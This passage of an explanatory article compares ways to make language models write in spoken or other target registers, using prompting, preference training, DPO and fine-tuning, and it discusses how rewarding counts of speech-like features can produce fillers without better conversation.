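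Fine-tuning works well here partly because the target is so narrow. But a model trained to write tweets may explain tax law poorly, so a developer might need a separate version for each register. Training on texts from the target register also doesn't guarantee that a model will use the register's features in the right proportions. Silem and colleagues' French model, for example, overused "yeah" after fine-tuning on real conversations.

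Another method, which Nieth and colleagues propose but haven't tested, is to train a model to reduce its register distance from human texts. A model that always wrote the same typical conversation would score badly. The distance can't be calculated for a single answer, so developers would have to reward answers in groups. Nieth and colleagues also warn that a text close to the human pattern may still be inaccurate or tell a poor story.

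### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it needs | What it changed | Known cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed prompt | A description of the wanted style | GPT-4's answers fell from 182 to 37 words | Answers may leave out too much |
| Preferences from listeners | About 20,000 pairs judged by ear | OLMo's answers fell from 211 to 175 words, or 96 with a prompt and examples | Sentences became no simpler |
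| DPO with SFT, in Japanese | Pairs of spoken-style and written-style answers | Spoken score rose from 2.91 to 3.44 with a prompt | Written score fell by 5% |
| Calibrated pairs | Rules that add dialect features at a chosen rate | Matching of withheld features rose by 0.173 | Little effect on a larger model |
| Fine-tuning on the register | Up to 2,000 human tweets | Most grammatical differences nearly disappeared | Fits one register |
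| Training on register distance | Human texts from each register and a tagger | Untested | A close match may still be a poor text |

The results in each row are measured differently, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. Prompting is the easiest to try. Fine-tuning suits a model with one job, such as playing users or characters. Preference pairs are more useful when a developer can judge which answer is better but has no large collection of suitable texts.

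### Contractions without conversation

Whatever the method, a developer who rewards a count of speech-like features may get the features and little else. Suppose someone asks a voice assistant how to roast potatoes, and it replies:

> So, um, you'll want to heat the oven to 200, and it's, like, 40 minutes for the potatoes, which you've peeled, and you'll need, you know, the rosemary, 30 grams of butter and two cloves of garlic.

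This reply has four contractions and three fillers in 37 words. A simpler one has a single contraction in 17 words:

> Heat the oven to 200 first. Tell me when it's hot, and we can do the potatoes.

A reward for contractions and fillers would favour the first reply, which is a written recipe with hesitations added. A cook would find the second much easier to use because it gives one instruction and then lets the cook respond.

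GPT-4's simulated phone calls had a similar fault. When the prompt asked for words like "oh" and "uh-huh", the model overused "oh" but still rarely used "uh-huh".

*SDiaReward* (2026) instead describes a reward model that scores a spoken reply together with the turns before it, partly on how spontaneous and colloquial the reply is. Such a model can penalize a reply that sounds casual but ignores what the other person just said. Testing a tuned model also requires several turns of conversation. Cho and colleagues tested only single answers, so they couldn't tell whether their tuned models would wait while the oven heated up or change the plan if the cook had no rosemary.
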